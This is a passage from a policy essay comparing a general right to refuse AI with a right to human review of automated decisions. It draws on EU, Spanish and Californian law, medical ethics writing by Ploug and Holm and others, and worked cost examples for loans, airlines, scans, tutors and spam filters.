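A California lender choosing between an opt-out and an appeal can compare the staff time each would need. Suppose it receives 50,000 applications and its software would refuse 10,000 of them. If 4% of applicants opt out, loan officers have to decide 2,000 applications, which takes 1,000 hours at 30 minutes each. If the lender offers an appeal instead and 5% of the people refused use it, reviewers handle 500 cases in 250 hours.

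If both kinds of case take the same time, appeals take fewer hours in total than opt-outs when more applicants opt out than are refused and then appeal, however many people apply. In this example, 4% opt out and 1% are refused and then appeal, so opt-outs take four times as many hours.

All of these figures are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to some of them.

| What changes | Hours for an opt-out | Hours for an appeal |
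|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 250 |
| The software refuses half of all applicants | 1,000 | 625 |
| 18% of people refused appeal | 1,000 | 900 |
| Each appeal takes two hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20% of applicants opt out | 5,000 | 250 |

An appeal rate of 18% is realistic in some fields. American patients appealed at that rate when their insurers refused them a place in a skilled nursing facility. Two hours per appeal is also reasonable, because the reviewer may have to read new evidence, find out what the software did and write a reply. A lender that expected many appeals that needed careful review might therefore save little by avoiding the opt-out.

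The opt-out rate is the hardest figure to predict. Most people in the hiring experiment preferred to have a human involved, but they didn't have to give up anything for it. Far fewer might choose a human if it meant waiting two weeks for an answer instead of a minute. This gives a lender that offers an opt-out a reason to keep human decisions slow. California requires opting out to be easy, but its opt-out rule sets no deadline for the human decision that follows.

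The comparison also leaves out who gets the staff's time. If the people who opted out were typical applicants, the software would have approved 1,600 of the 2,000, and the loan officers would spend 800 of their 1,000 hours on people who would have got their loans anyway. Every hour spent on appeals goes to someone the software refused. Appeals therefore seem a much better use of staff time for correcting mistakes.

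People who opt out may not be typical, though. A woman who missed payments because she was in hospital has good reason to expect a scoring formula to rate her poorly, and a human decision at the start could spare her a wrongful refusal and the wait for an appeal. Counting hours also leaves out that wait, and it doesn't show whether the loan officers decide the 2,000 cases better or worse than the software would have.

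The software would still refuse about 9,600 of the 48,000 applicants who do not opt out. If the lender offered only an opt-out, none of those refused would have an appeal under the California rules. An opt-out helps people who foresee a problem, but most people find out that software has misjudged them only when it refuses them. A lender could offer both an opt-out and an appeal, which at the original rates would take 1,240 hours, only 240 more than the opt-out alone.

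Besides the staff hours, an opt-out requires the lender to maintain a complete second process for making loans, with its own criteria and trained staff, even though those staff see only 4% of applications. Loan officers who decide so few cases may gradually get worse at deciding them.

### Talking to a human before buying a financial product

Some laws give people access to a human even when there is no automated decision to avoid or appeal. One is the EU's 2023 directive on financial services sold at a distance, such as online. Member states had to apply it from 19 June 2026, according to Arendt's *New framework on financial services contracts concluded at a distance*. It mainly affects products that aren't covered by a more specific EU law.

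The directive deals with companies that explain their products through chatbots, automated financial advice or similar tools. Its preamble (Council of the EU, 2023) says that consumers should always be able to obtain human intervention before signing a contract, free of charge and during the company's business hours. The European Parliament describes this as a right to request a human so that consumers can better understand how the contract will affect their finances.

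Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that she can withdraw her savings early "subject to conditions". She can ask for a person to explain what the conditions would cost her, and she does not have to show that the chatbot made a mistake.

The right becomes weaker once the customer has signed the contract. Under the preamble, she should be able to request a human in justified cases, if this does not place an undue burden on the company. Examples include renewing a contract, running into major difficulties and needing further explanation of the terms.

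The directive and Article 22 of the GDPR both use the phrase "human intervention", but under the GDPR the human must be able to change a decision, while under the directive the human is there to explain a contract and may have no power to alter it. The right in the directive therefore does little for a consumer who wants better terms or has been turned down.

### Spain's customer service law

Spain has gone further with Law 10/2025, which sets minimum standards for customer service (BOE, 2025). The preamble says companies may use AI to communicate with customers, but calls it fundamental that customers who want personal attention can get it from trained people.

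A company cannot make an automated answering system the only way to get help by telephone. If a customer asks to speak to a person, the company must provide one, within three minutes in at least 95% of cases on average, according to Clifford Chance's *Píldoras legales sobre protección de consumidores (I)* (2026). A customer who is unhappy with how the operator handles the call can ask for a supervisor.

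Spanish law lets customers of certain companies speak to a person when they phone with a query. It covers companies of any size that provide certain basic services, including postal services, water, energy and passenger transport. It also covers other companies that sell mainly to consumers if they or their group have at least 250 workers, annual turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. A query includes any request for information about something the customer has bought, so someone waiting for a parcel can phone a large retailer and have a person tell them when it will arrive, even if a chatbot has already told them correctly.

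Of the laws described here, this comes closest to a general right to refuse AI, because customers can ask for a person without pointing to a decision, an error or any other reason. But it is more limited than a general right. A machine can still answer the phone first, and the customer has to ask for a person. The law doesn't cover small online shops unless they sell one of the basic services. The three-minute standard also allows exceptions, so a company that receives 10,000 requests for an operator in a month could keep 500 of those callers waiting longer.

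Financial and telecoms companies follow their own sector's rules first. The Spanish law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2026) describes a similar rule that bars insurers with a telephone service from relying on automated answering. Under the insurers' rules, a call counts as effectively answered when the caller can explain why they are calling and ask for an operator. Read literally, this is a lower standard than putting the caller through to one.

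The law came into force on 28 December 2025. Companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, according to the law firm Monlex (2026), although the law's preamble still mentions a six-month period. Monlex advises hotels and other affected businesses to let callers switch from a bot to a person at any point from the start of the call. That would be better for customers than having to finish the bot's questions first.

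A company could comply with the law and still rely heavily on AI. The operator who takes the call may read out an answer that software has suggested, so the customer may not get an independent opinion. This hardly matters for a question about a parcel, but it matters more if the customer is disputing a bill that the same software produced.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

A customer who thinks they are already talking to a person on the phone has no reason to ask for one. Shany therefore treats knowing that AI is in use as the first step towards any choice about it. The Blueprint included a separate principle that people should know when an automated system is in use. In its declaration on digital rights, the EU also commits to informing people when they interact with AI.

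The EU's AI Act contains a more definite duty. Its preamble, which Shany quotes, calls for telling people when they are dealing with AI, unless a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would realise it anyway. Companies should also consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, if the system is meant to interact with them. There are exceptions for law enforcement.

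The test is easy to apply to a text box labelled "virtual assistant". It is harder to apply when the chat window shows a first name and a photograph, or when a voice hesitates like a person's. Whether customers guess correctly might depend on how observant or tired they are. A company could tell customers that they are talking to an AI in one sentence at the start of the conversation, so it has little excuse for relying on the exception in a doubtful case.

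The timing of the disclosure also matters. If a company mentions the AI only at the end of a call, the customer has lost the chance to choose a human and may already have told the AI something she would have told only a person. OMB's 2024 memorandum addressed this by asking agencies to notify people, wherever feasible, before AI took an action that significantly affected them.

A duty to disclose AI conversations would not require the lender to tell the borrower that a machine had scored her application, because she never talked to the software. To learn that, she depends on the separate rules about automated decisions, such as the GDPR's duty to inform her or California's notice. A rule about interacting with AI also would not obviously apply to a human operator who reads out a machine's answers.

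Shany argues that knowing about an AI system may be meaningless if a person can do nothing about it, so disclosure provides a basis for a right to refuse in some circumstances. "Meaningless" seems too strong, because a customer who knows she is talking to a chatbot can check its answer, keep private matters to herself or go to another company. But these options help much less when she is dealing with the only office that can pay her benefits.

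## Arguments for a general right to refuse AI

A patient often has as little choice as the benefits claimant, because few people with a suspicious lump can go to a second hospital that doesn't use AI. The case for refusing AI is also most developed in medicine.

### A diagnosis by doctors alone

In 2020 the bioethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued that patients should be able to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning. They wrote in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2023) that this right would let a patient insist that doctors alone produce her diagnosis and plan, but not demand that the hospital give up AI equipment altogether. Their 2020 argument did not address treatment that AI controls, such as robotic surgery.

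They offered three grounds. One is that doctors help patients work out what they want. A singer with throat cancer might have to choose between an operation that could ruin her voice and a treatment that is slightly less likely to cure her. Software can compare the survival rates, but a doctor can find out how much singing matters to her. Ploug and Holm later added that explaining a diagnosis is a moral act, because the doctor has to judge what the patient can take in, what she wants to know and where she is vulnerable. This is a good reason to involve a doctor, but a weaker reason to keep AI out of the diagnosis, since the doctor could have the same conversation about a tumour that software found.

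Another argument is that AI systems can be biased and opaque. Ploug and Holm cite an algorithm that many health care providers used to select patients for extra care. Researchers found that removing its racial bias would raise the percentage of Black patients in the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. A Black patient who knew this would have had good reason to refuse. Doctors can be biased too, but Ploug and Holm think they are easier to question, because a doctor can set out the premises of a diagnosis and retrace the reasoning, which nobody can fully do for many AI systems.

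The last argument concerns AI's effects on society. A patient may accept that the software is right about her and still refuse it because she fears that doctors who rely on it will lose their skills. More accurate software might reassure someone who fears a wrong diagnosis, but it would not address this concern. By 2023 Ploug and Holm thought the right was best justified in this way, as a protection for the citizen "as a political actor". They required that the patient's concerns be rational and meet the standard of public reason, which means roughly that she must be able to defend them without relying on a religion or philosophy that other citizens don't share.

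### Whether the patient's reasons matter

Iñigo de Miguel Beriain, who works on law and bioethics, replied the same year. He agreed that the right should exist but rejected the rationality test, because hospitals applying it would have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. Under Ploug and Holm's condition, a hospital would respect one patient's refusal based on worry about doctors' skills, but might dismiss another's based on the belief that God gave the work of healing to people. Yet doctors let Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions without assessing their theology. De Miguel Beriain bases the right on individual autonomy and social pluralism, which would protect both patients.

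That seems fairer, but it means the hospital can't reject a refusal because the patient's reason is bad. De Miguel Beriain therefore limits the right by its consequences. A patient could not insist on refusing AI in at least three circumstances: if the refusal conflicted with a doctor's duty to avoid unnecessary harm and futile treatment, if honouring it cost too much, or if it deprived other patients of adequate care.

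Even a few refusals could affect other patients. Suppose a radiology department has 100 hours of doctors' time a week, just enough to read 1,000 scans at six minutes each with AI. Without AI, each scan takes 12 minutes. If 50 patients refuse AI, their scans take 10 hours, leaving time for only 900 of the other 950, so 50 patients who had no objection to AI wait another week. Whether they still receive adequate care depends on what the scans are for.

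The limit on harm is harder to apply. Patients may refuse treatment even if they will die without it, but that only requires the doctor to stop. A patient who refuses AI wants the doctor to make a diagnosis by a method that may be worse. If unaided diagnosis became much less reliable than AI, a doctor could decline to offer it, leaving the patient to choose between AI and no diagnosis, so the patient's right would shrink as the software improved. *The ethics of machine learning-based clinical decision support* makes a similar objection. Patients generally have no right to outdated procedures, and health systems could come under strain if they had to keep a conventional alternative to every AI tool.

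A right to refuse AI has little practical value unless patients have an alternative. *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey, quotes a respondent who thought that unless patients have an equally available option, "it's not really a right that can be enacted". *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* likewise says that refusal is meaningful only when a clinically reasonable alternative exists. A hospital may have no duty to preserve doctors' ability to work without AI for the few patients who refuse it, but once doctors lose that ability, patients can no longer refuse.

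### A second opinion instead

By 2023 Ploug and Holm had found three weaknesses in refusal as a protection for patients. Refusing AI helps a patient avoid a wrong diagnosis but doesn't correct the software. The patient also loses any benefit the software would have brought. As those benefits grow, more patients will probably give up the protection to get them, much as people agree to consent forms without thinking.

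Ploug and Holm prefer a right to a second opinion, which the health service would have to arrange. It could come from another AI system, but that system has to be independent of the first, because a fixed model that gets a case wrong will get it wrong again if given the same data. If each of two systems misses 10 of every 100 tumours and their mistakes are unrelated, only about one tumour in 100 will be missed by both. But if developers trained them on much the same scans, they may miss nearly the same ten.

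They also argue that patients should have a right to choose a diagnosis by AI alone if it is likely to produce a better outcome than one involving a human. They present this as the counterpart of Article 22, so a patient could refuse a solely automated decision or insist on one.

For a patient who fears mistakes, a second opinion is probably better than refusal, because she keeps the benefit of the software and gains a check on it. But a second opinion from another machine does not help a patient who worries about AI's effect on doctors' skills or who has a religious objection. In slides for a talk in Basel, Holm (2024) still listed a right to refuse AI and receive "human only" care alongside a right to a second opinion.

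*The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare*, a 2025 paper by Ploug, Holm and three colleagues in the Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine, called for patients to have rights to an explanation, to give or withdraw consent, and to seek a second opinion. It also called for a right to refuse diagnosis or screening that uses publicly available data without their consent. Withdrawing consent can stop the use of the software, but it does not by itself guarantee that a doctor will do the work instead.

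### What a hospital can switch off

Current law only partly settles whether patients can refuse AI. A patient in Britain can refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* says it is less clear whether she can stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse slides of her tissue. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* finds that neither the EU nor the Council of Europe explicitly recognises a patient's right not to be subject to automated medical decisions. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* describes a proposed EU charter of digital patients' rights that would include this right and a right to meaningful human contact.

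Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make it harder to say what a patient is refusing, because a hospital may use them to write notes, look up research, rank patients by risk and suggest treatments. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that doctors ask exactly what the patient objects to and then work out which uses they can avoid.

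Some writers separate two requests that a patient might make by saying "don't use AI on me." A patient who asks her doctor not to enter her history into an outside company's model is asking the doctor to refrain from something, and this can be a strong claim. A patient who wants the hospital to provide a separate service without AI is asking for staff and time, which is harder to justify. On this view, autonomy alone does not entitle patients to choose the tools their doctors think with. Temsah and colleagues compare AI to a trainee who takes part in an operation. Patients have an interest in knowing about the trainee, but the trainee's part is not a separate treatment that they can accept or decline.

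Temsah and colleagues' approach is practical, and it takes some refusals more seriously than critics of the right do. A patient from a group that barely appears in a model's training or testing data may have good reason to doubt that it works for her. They also say that refusing should not disadvantage patients, but they accept that it may mean a slower review and a less thorough synthesis of their records. A hospital that promises not to punish patients for refusing therefore can't always promise them equally good care.

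Some AI systems offer no choice. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* gives the example of software that scans medical records and warns staff when a patient is at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Neither patients nor clinicians can typically opt out of it.

### Wanting a person to deal with

The man with the parcel objects to talking to a chatbot, but the medical argument applies whether or not he likes chatbots. Shany's proposed right to human-to-human interaction is closer to his complaint. It might cover being nursed by a person, having a human tutor, discussing one's work with colleagues or reaching a person in a call centre.

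Shany bases the right mainly on what people lose when software replaces human company: empathy, solidarity, compassion, humour and friendship. Some people may experience this as dehumanising, or as a form of social deprivation. Shany also extends the arguments about automated decisions to other interactions with AI. For example, an AI tutor that holds a pupil back from harder problems has made a small decision about her, although people wouldn't normally call the lesson a decision. Bias and a failure to give reasons can do harm there too, and Shany cites the SCHUFA case to show how hard it can be to separate a decision from other dealings with an algorithm.

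Shany does not claim that the right already exists. It would need a moral case, a practical problem to solve and broad political support, and it did not yet have that support. It would not cover trivial dealings, such as film recommendations, so a customer's problem with a parcel might not qualify. Spain's customer service law already gives that customer more than Shany's right might give.

This proposal has a difficulty of its own, because a law can provide a person but can't make that person compassionate. A call centre worker with a script and a three-minute target may offer less compassion than a patient chatbot. The argument works better for nursing and teaching, where people often spend enough time together to form a relationship. A lonely man in a care home has a much stronger claim to a human nurse than a shopper has to a human shop assistant.

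### Having to use AI oneself

A nurse or lecturer whose employer tells her to use a chatbot has a different complaint, because she has to operate it herself. *The Right to Resist* (Furze, 2025) discusses an open letter asserting educators' right to refuse AI. The letter claims only a personal right and does not call for teachers to ban AI or impose their refusal on colleagues and students. Furze argues that teaching people to use ChatGPT is not the job of a kindergarten numeracy teacher or a university biologist.

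A resolution by American college writing teachers affirms that both instructors and students may refuse generative AI in the writing classroom. Reid has defended such refusals as a matter of conscience. Bucknell University's *Conscience Is Not One-Sided* agrees that no institution should require all its teachers to use AI, but finds Reid's argument incomplete. Daly argued in 2026 that nobody should have to use chatbots in academic work.

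These refusals can conflict. A lecturer who keeps AI out of her course also keeps it from a student who wants to use it, and a lecturer may have to set another exercise for a student who refuses it. The open letter avoids the problem by limiting the right to the teacher's own use. The great advantage of this limit is that the school does not have to find a human to replace the machine, since the teacher is already there and willing to do the work. Her employer can still fairly object if she takes twice as long, or if using the software is the job.

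In *The Right to Refuse AI*, Da Ros (2026) bases a legal case for dissent on protecting the environment, human dignity in care, and freedom of thought. She argues that a pluralist constitutional system should balance the widespread adoption of AI with a right to dissent, especially when someone has ethical or professional concerns.

Unlike the other grounds for refusal, concern for the environment has nothing to do with how AI treats the person who refuses. A researcher might decline to use a chatbot because of the electricity it needs, however well it works. Her refusal would save very little, but many countries respect a pacifist's refusal to fight even though it doesn't end the war. However, the same ground would let her refuse to fly to a conference or use the laboratory's freezers, so lawmakers would have to explain why AI is special.

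The argument from freedom of thought fits AI better, because a chatbot that drafts an essay may well influence what its user believes. The argument from dignity in care can set a doctor's claim against her patients' claims. If she refuses on principle to use a system that makes better diagnoses, her patients lose something Ploug and Holm think they have a right to be offered. A large hospital could send those patients to another doctor, but a village practice with only one doctor could not.

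### Living without AI

In *Avoiding AI is hard*, the computer scientist Kang makes the broadest claim, that people should be able to disengage from AI systems entirely without being excluded or disadvantaged. Kang bases this on autonomy and on a fear that people who can't or won't use AI will lose access to essential services. In India, for example, only 12% of people over 15 count as digitally literate.

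Many of those people need an office counter or a paper form. They would benefit from one whether or not AI processed their requests afterwards, so their difficulties support a right to offline access more clearly than a right to live without AI. Kang's examples also include AI that manages city traffic, and a driver can't have the traffic lights run differently just for her. Kang compares AI to electricity, which a society cannot easily remove once it depends on it. This comparison explains why Kang wants to act soon, but it also suggests that part of the right is already unattainable.

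A manifesto that The Conversation published in 2023 argues for a selective right to refuse AI. It proposes "AI-free sanctuaries", named after the churches and monasteries where oppressed people once found refuge, to protect people's ability to think for themselves. It has four provisional articles. People could opt out of AI support in sensitive areas of their choosing, for as long as they liked. Opting out would never have economic or social drawbacks. Everyone would have a right to a final determination by a human. Public authorities would work with civil society and companies to define which sensitive areas, such as education and health, and which groups, such as children, to shield from intrusive AI.

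The opt-out and the protected areas can conflict. If the authorities make primary schools AI-free, a dyslexic pupil who relies on an AI reading aid may lose it, although she never asked to be protected from AI. Nobody can guarantee that opting out will have no drawbacks, either. A pupil who opts out of a good AI tutor may learn less even if her school treats her impeccably. The authorities can also withdraw protections. About a dozen American cities restricted police use of facial recognition between 2019 and 2021, and many began to back away from those restrictions in 2022 as people came to think that crime was rising.

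*Automation Anxiety And a Right to Freedom from Automated Systems and AI* (Bhorat, 2023) starts from abilities that people want to keep: to work, to know where what they read and watch comes from, and to make their own decisions. Bhorat traces unease about automation from Aristotle to the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century, and treats it as a legitimate basis for an entitlement. Others could object that people's anxiety shows what they care about but doesn't establish that anyone owes it to them, though workers who fear for their wages also have an interest at stake.

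The better objection is that the three abilities need very different laws. In 2016 the South African supermarket chain Pick n Pay tried out self-service tills, but it dropped the trial after the country's largest union federation threatened a boycott. To protect their jobs, the cashiers needed to stop other people from using the tills, including customers who liked them. A personal right to refuse to deal with a machine would not have done that, and neither would labels on AI-generated pictures, which Bhorat also wants.

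Bhorat does not want to dismantle modern technology. Bhorat's earlier essay, *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, calls the right "qualified" and also defends it on the grounds that people need alternatives in case the technology fails. That is a good argument for keeping some human services open during a power cut, but it applies just as much to people who are happy to use AI the rest of the time.

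### Refusals that are not one right

These writers often use the same word for different kinds of refusal. The table sorts the proposals by what the person wants to avoid, and several proposals cover more than one kind of refusal.

| What the person refuses | Example | Who defends a right to refuse it | What would satisfy the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being decided about by AI | A borrower whom software turned down | Bhorat and the manifesto in The Conversation | A human who makes the decision or can change it |
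| Being spoken to by AI | A customer asking a chatbot about a parcel | Shany | A person to talk to, even one who decides nothing |
| Being treated or taught by AI | A patient who wants a doctor's own diagnosis | Ploug and Holm, Shany and the manifesto | A professional who does the work without AI |
| Having to use AI oneself | A lecturer whose university wants her to mark essays with a chatbot | Furze, Da Ros and Daly | Permission to do the work another way |

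Kang's right would cover every row and also systems that people share, such as traffic control.

Granting one of these rights does not necessarily grant the others. If a doctor explains a diagnosis that software made, the patient has had human contact but not a human diagnosis. A radiologist she never meets could give her a human diagnosis without any contact. The borrower could speak to a loan officer who has no power to approve her loan. One person's right may even override another's, as when a doctor refuses to use the system that her patient has chosen.

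The duties also fall on different organisations. A lender would need staff with authority over loans, a retailer would need people to answer the phone, and a hospital would need doctors who can still diagnose without AI. An employer might only have to let a lecturer who wants to work without AI do so. Someone could therefore accept the lecturer's claim in full and reject the patient's, or the other way round.

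### Whether anyone can opt out

*Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* (Kane, 2026), an essay published in June 2026 by the research institute Data & Society, asks whether people can have a real choice to refuse AI. Kane's model of proper consent is medical research, where participants learn what a study is for, its risks and how the researchers will store their data, and can usually withdraw at any time. AI makes this kind of consent harder. Some studies use software to predict people's mental health from their phones' location, call logs and screen time, and the researchers cannot fully explain how it reaches its conclusions, so they have trouble telling participants what they are agreeing to.

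Outside research, people commonly try to limit what companies collect by turning off certain settings or giving up the service. Kane regards both as false choices. Turning off a setting may achieve little, because companies can get the missing data elsewhere. For example, someone who hides her location from a social network still has to reveal it to a taxi app. Giving up her smartphone would work better, but it could cut her off from her friends and community.

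This is a strong objection to relying on settings and consent forms for personal data, because people can't see their data moving between companies. It is weaker when people can see whether their refusal is honoured. For example, a caller knows whether a human has picked up the phone, and a lecturer knows whether she is using a chatbot.

Kane does not conclude that refusal is pointless, and points to phone-free gatherings, office workers who resist adopting AI, and Californian rideshare drivers who are organising against self-driving cars. The drivers are most like the South African cashiers. They could easily avoid riding in self-driving cars, but that would not protect their jobs if everyone else kept riding in them.

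## Human review compared with a general right to refuse AI

Someone could sympathise with the rideshare drivers and the patient who wants a doctor's own diagnosis, and still think a general right to refuse AI is the wrong law. The main alternative is to let organisations use AI widely, as long as anyone who receives a serious decision can get a person to correct it.

### The argument for review

The argument against a general right to refuse AI begins with how widely AI is used. Payment systems, search engines and spam filters all use it, so it is hard to say where dealing with AI begins, and nobody can avoid it without giving up much of modern life. Most of these uses matter very little to the people they affect. Other customers or taxpayers have to pay for a parallel service run by people, and it may be slower or less accurate than the software. The priority is to let people get serious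 mistakes corrected, and human review does that at lower cost than a parallel service. On this argument, the law should guarantee review of serious decisions but not give people a blanket right to choose whether they deal with AI.

Nobody prominent seems to have made this whole argument. Its parts come mostly from people who were arguing about something else.

Commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, discussed the article in which Kang called for a right to live without AI. One wrote that every Google search, every iPhone spellcheck and nearly every electronic payment relies on AI. Others complained that the article never defined AI, or thought that people who refuse AI should pay the extra cost.

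Businesses made a similar complaint about the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Director Prabhakar* (2022) called its definition of an automated system "extremely broad". According to Axios' *The coming clash over AI executive orders* (2023), the Chamber also thought that making the principles binding on federal agencies and contractors would be too burdensome, and hard to enforce without guidance. The Chamber did not propose human review as an alternative. *White House AI Bill of Rights Is All Wrong* (Castro, 2022) rejected special rules for algorithms, arguing that existing laws against discrimination and unlawful surveillance already apply to them.

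*Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (2020) comes closest to stating a preference for review. The commissioner had consulted on a right to object to automated decisions. The response recommended a "right to negotiate with a human" after the software has decided, partly because people can hardly give informed consent to a complex system that weighs many factors. Negotiation could go further than review, since a refused borrower might offer to take a smaller loan. But the response dealt only with decisions, not with whether people should be able to avoid a chatbot.

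The claim that people may do worse than software comes from Huq and Lobel, who used it against a right to a human decision.

### What counts as dealing with AI

The AI Act includes a duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI, so the European Commission (2026) had to define an interaction with AI. Under its guidelines of 20 July, a system interacts with someone if the two can exchange information or actions and the system responds to what the person does. One question and one answer are enough. Spam filters and gates that recognise faces do not count, because people have no exchange with them.

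For the duty to apply, the interaction must also be direct. If a call centre worker uses AI to help write her answers, the customer is still dealing with her, so the duty does not apply. But a company cannot avoid the duty merely because an employee *could* check what the chatbot writes.

A right to refuse could use this definition. The man with the parcel could then refuse the chatbot, and spam filters would be unaffected, so the commenters are wrong if they think nobody can separate the uses of AI that people could refuse from those they couldn't.

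But this line leaves out much of what people want to refuse. A patient does not interact with the software that analyzes her scan. An online loan application is a borderline case, because the applicant enters her details and gets an answer a minute later, but this is hardly a conversation. The Commission's definition works because it is meant only to help people judge how far to trust the information a system gives them. To include the scan, a law would need to cover any AI that affects a person, and it would then cover the spam filter again.

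The right to human review also has unclear limits. Courts have spent years working out when a decision is "solely" automated and which decisions are significant. The difficulty of defining an interaction with AI is therefore a good objection to an unlimited right to refuse AI, but it is a weak objection if the right covers only certain uses.

### Low stakes and other people's money

Defenders of a right to refuse AI can accept that most uses of AI are trivial. Shany, for example, would exclude film recommendations from the right. But letting people refuse some trivial uses would cost providers very little. A film service could list its catalogue alphabetically for anyone who turned recommendations off, without hiring anybody. Refusal becomes expensive when a person has to do the machine's work.

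A use of AI that is trivial for most people can be serious for a few. A telephone bot is a minor nuisance to most callers, but it may shut out someone with a severe stammer. The White House noted that the law may already require a human alternative in some cases, as a reasonable accommodation for people with disabilities.

When people refuse AI, the effect on others varies a great deal. Suppose an airline receives 100,000 enquiries a month, and each costs it €0.20 if a chatbot answers and €5 if a person does. If a fifth of customers insist on a person, the airline spends an extra €96,000 a month. Spread over a million passengers, that is about 10 cents each. A hospital has a harder problem, because refusals take up doctors' time and other patients wait longer.

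The airline could charge people who refuse AI, as some commenters suggested. Kang's version of the right would forbid this, since it rules out any disadvantage for refusing. A €4.80 charge seems tolerable for a phone call about a holiday, but would be unfair to someone asking why her benefits have stopped.

Human reviewers may also do the work badly. Michigan used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* reports that about 44% of the fraud accusations made by people working with the system were false. That was far better than MiDAS alone, so people it accused were right to want human review, but with an error rate that high they had little reason to trust the reviewer.

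A patient who knowingly accepts a higher risk of a wrong diagnosis would bear most of the harm herself, which is a reason to let her choose. The argument from accuracy is stronger when mistakes harm other people, as they would if a bank let customers opt out of software that detects stolen cards.

### What review leaves out

Human review usually comes after the harm. For example, a tenant who has already moved out doesn't get her flat back just because a reviewer later agrees with her. *Human Review of Automated Decision*, which discusses decisions based on data about people's mental health, describes review as a step after the fact and warns that some systems may need to be changed or stopped instead.

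A right to human review can also fail to cover decisions that involve only a "token human", as the response to the Canadian commissioner put it. A right to refuse AI avoids this problem only if the people who provide the human service don't consult AI themselves. If they do, somebody has to decide how much they may use it.

A right to human review does not help people who want care or conversation from a human instead of an AI, because there may be no decision to change. Supporters of review can only reply that wanting human company is not a strong enough interest to justify a legal right, which is hard to defend for someone who lives in a care home.

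Review also depends on people knowing about the software and complaining. Rotenberg (2026), who directs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, supports a right to challenge automated decisions before a human reviewer, but thinks individuals cannot realistically find the errors and biases in complex systems alone. Rotenberg wants regulators, courts and ombudspersons to share that work, and wants bans on some uses, including fully automating decisions that call for human judgment and due process.

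This is a serious weakness of review, but refusal shares it, because the borrower would have to know about the software *before* it decides.

The last reply is that people who can leave put pressure on the organisation. Bhorat concedes that a right to be free of AI "seems absurd" when so much depends on AI, but thinks such a right could mean giving people alternatives or leverage. If half of an airline's customers abandon its chatbot for the phone, the airline has a good reason to improve the chatbot. Human reviews also create some pressure because each one takes staff time, but that pressure applies only to decisions.

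It is uncertain how much pressure opt-outs create in practice. Stucke argues in *AI Antitrust and Privacy* that the opt-out rights granted by eighteen American states are helping dominant data companies stay dominant. Those rights concern personal data, not human service, so the comparison is loose. Still, a right that few people use could leave a company's business unchanged while letting it say that its customers had a choice. A benefits office does not risk losing business, because the people it serves have nowhere else to go.

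### Five cases

A government could create both rights, as the White House proposed in the Blueprint. If it can create only one, which is better depends on the case. The table compares the two rights on the assumption that each works as its supporters intend.

| Case | What review gives | What a right to refuse gives | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refused loan | A new look at the refusal, with any new evidence | A loan officer from the start | The lender, and other borrowers through higher charges |
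| An airline chatbot | Usually nothing, because it makes no significant decision | A person to talk to | The airline, and then its passengers |
| A scan read by AI | A second reading, if the patient asks | A reading by a doctor alone | The health service for either, and other patients through longer waits |
| A compulsory AI tutor | Another look at a grade or a place in a class | Lessons from a person | The school, and classmates who get less of the teacher's time |
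| A spam filter | The release of a blocked message | An unfiltered inbox | The email company for a review, and the recipient for an unfiltered inbox |

Human review helps the borrower most, because she has a specific decision to contest and may have evidence that would change it. A right to refuse would help her if she expected a poor score. But if many people with poor prospects chose a loan officer for that reason, that group would default more often, say at a rate of 10% compared with 2% for other borrowers. The lender would want to charge the group more or approve fewer of them, which would also penalise reliable borrowers who dislike software. If the law forbade that, the other borrowers would have to cover the losses.

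Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a customer that she can change her flight for free, and the airline then charges her €150. She needs an employee who can read the chat and correct the charge, but neither right quite guarantees that. Article 22 is unlikely to help because the charge is probably too small to count as a significant decision. A right to refuse would get her a person on the phone, but that person might not be able to refund the money.

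In the scan example, neither right would protect a patient whose tumour the software misses. People ask for a review when they receive bad news, but she is told that her scan is clear. Refusing AI would not rule out a missed tumour, because doctors miss some too. If a radiologist with AI missed 5 tumours in every 100 and a radiologist alone missed 8, refusing AI would raise her risk. In that case, Lobel's right to demand automation would be more useful to her. She would benefit most from a check that she doesn't have to request, such as a second reading of scans that the software has marked as clear.

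An AI tutor at school is the hardest case for people who think human review is enough. A pupil has to go to school, and her parents may not be able to afford a different school. Review could correct a grade the software gave her, but it wouldn't change her lessons. Letting pupils refuse the tutor could, however, reduce the time a teacher has for the rest of the class. A teacher who gives three of her 30 pupils a separate 15-minute lesson has only 45 minutes of the hour left for the other 27.

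Parents might prefer to decide together. Horasis' *The Writ and the Machine* describes a bill that would let towns decide whether to adopt AI in their own schools, and on what terms. That would give parents some influence without making a teacher run two lessons at once, but it wouldn't help a family that loses the vote. *Human Dignity*, a review of some draft principles for an age of AI, finds the same tension in a promise that every person and every community may choose how much technology to live with. The reviewer suggests, uneasily, that some personal choices may be incompatible with staying in some communities, which is a lot to ask of a child whose community is the local school.

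*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which more than 900 people have signed, calls for humans to choose whether to delegate decisions to AI. It does not specify which humans, so a school board that buys an AI tutor and a pupil who refuses to use it could both cite the declaration in support.

Whether people should be able to refuse a spam filter depends on who is refusing. Someone who turns off the filter on her own inbox has to delete the junk herself, and there is little reason to stop her. Senders cannot have the same right because, as one of the Hacker News commenters pointed out, spammers would opt out. Recipients can check the filter's decisions by looking in the spam folder, but senders occasionally need human review. A small firm whose invoices keep disappearing, for example, may badly need a person at the email company to unblock its address.

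### Refusal in listed fields

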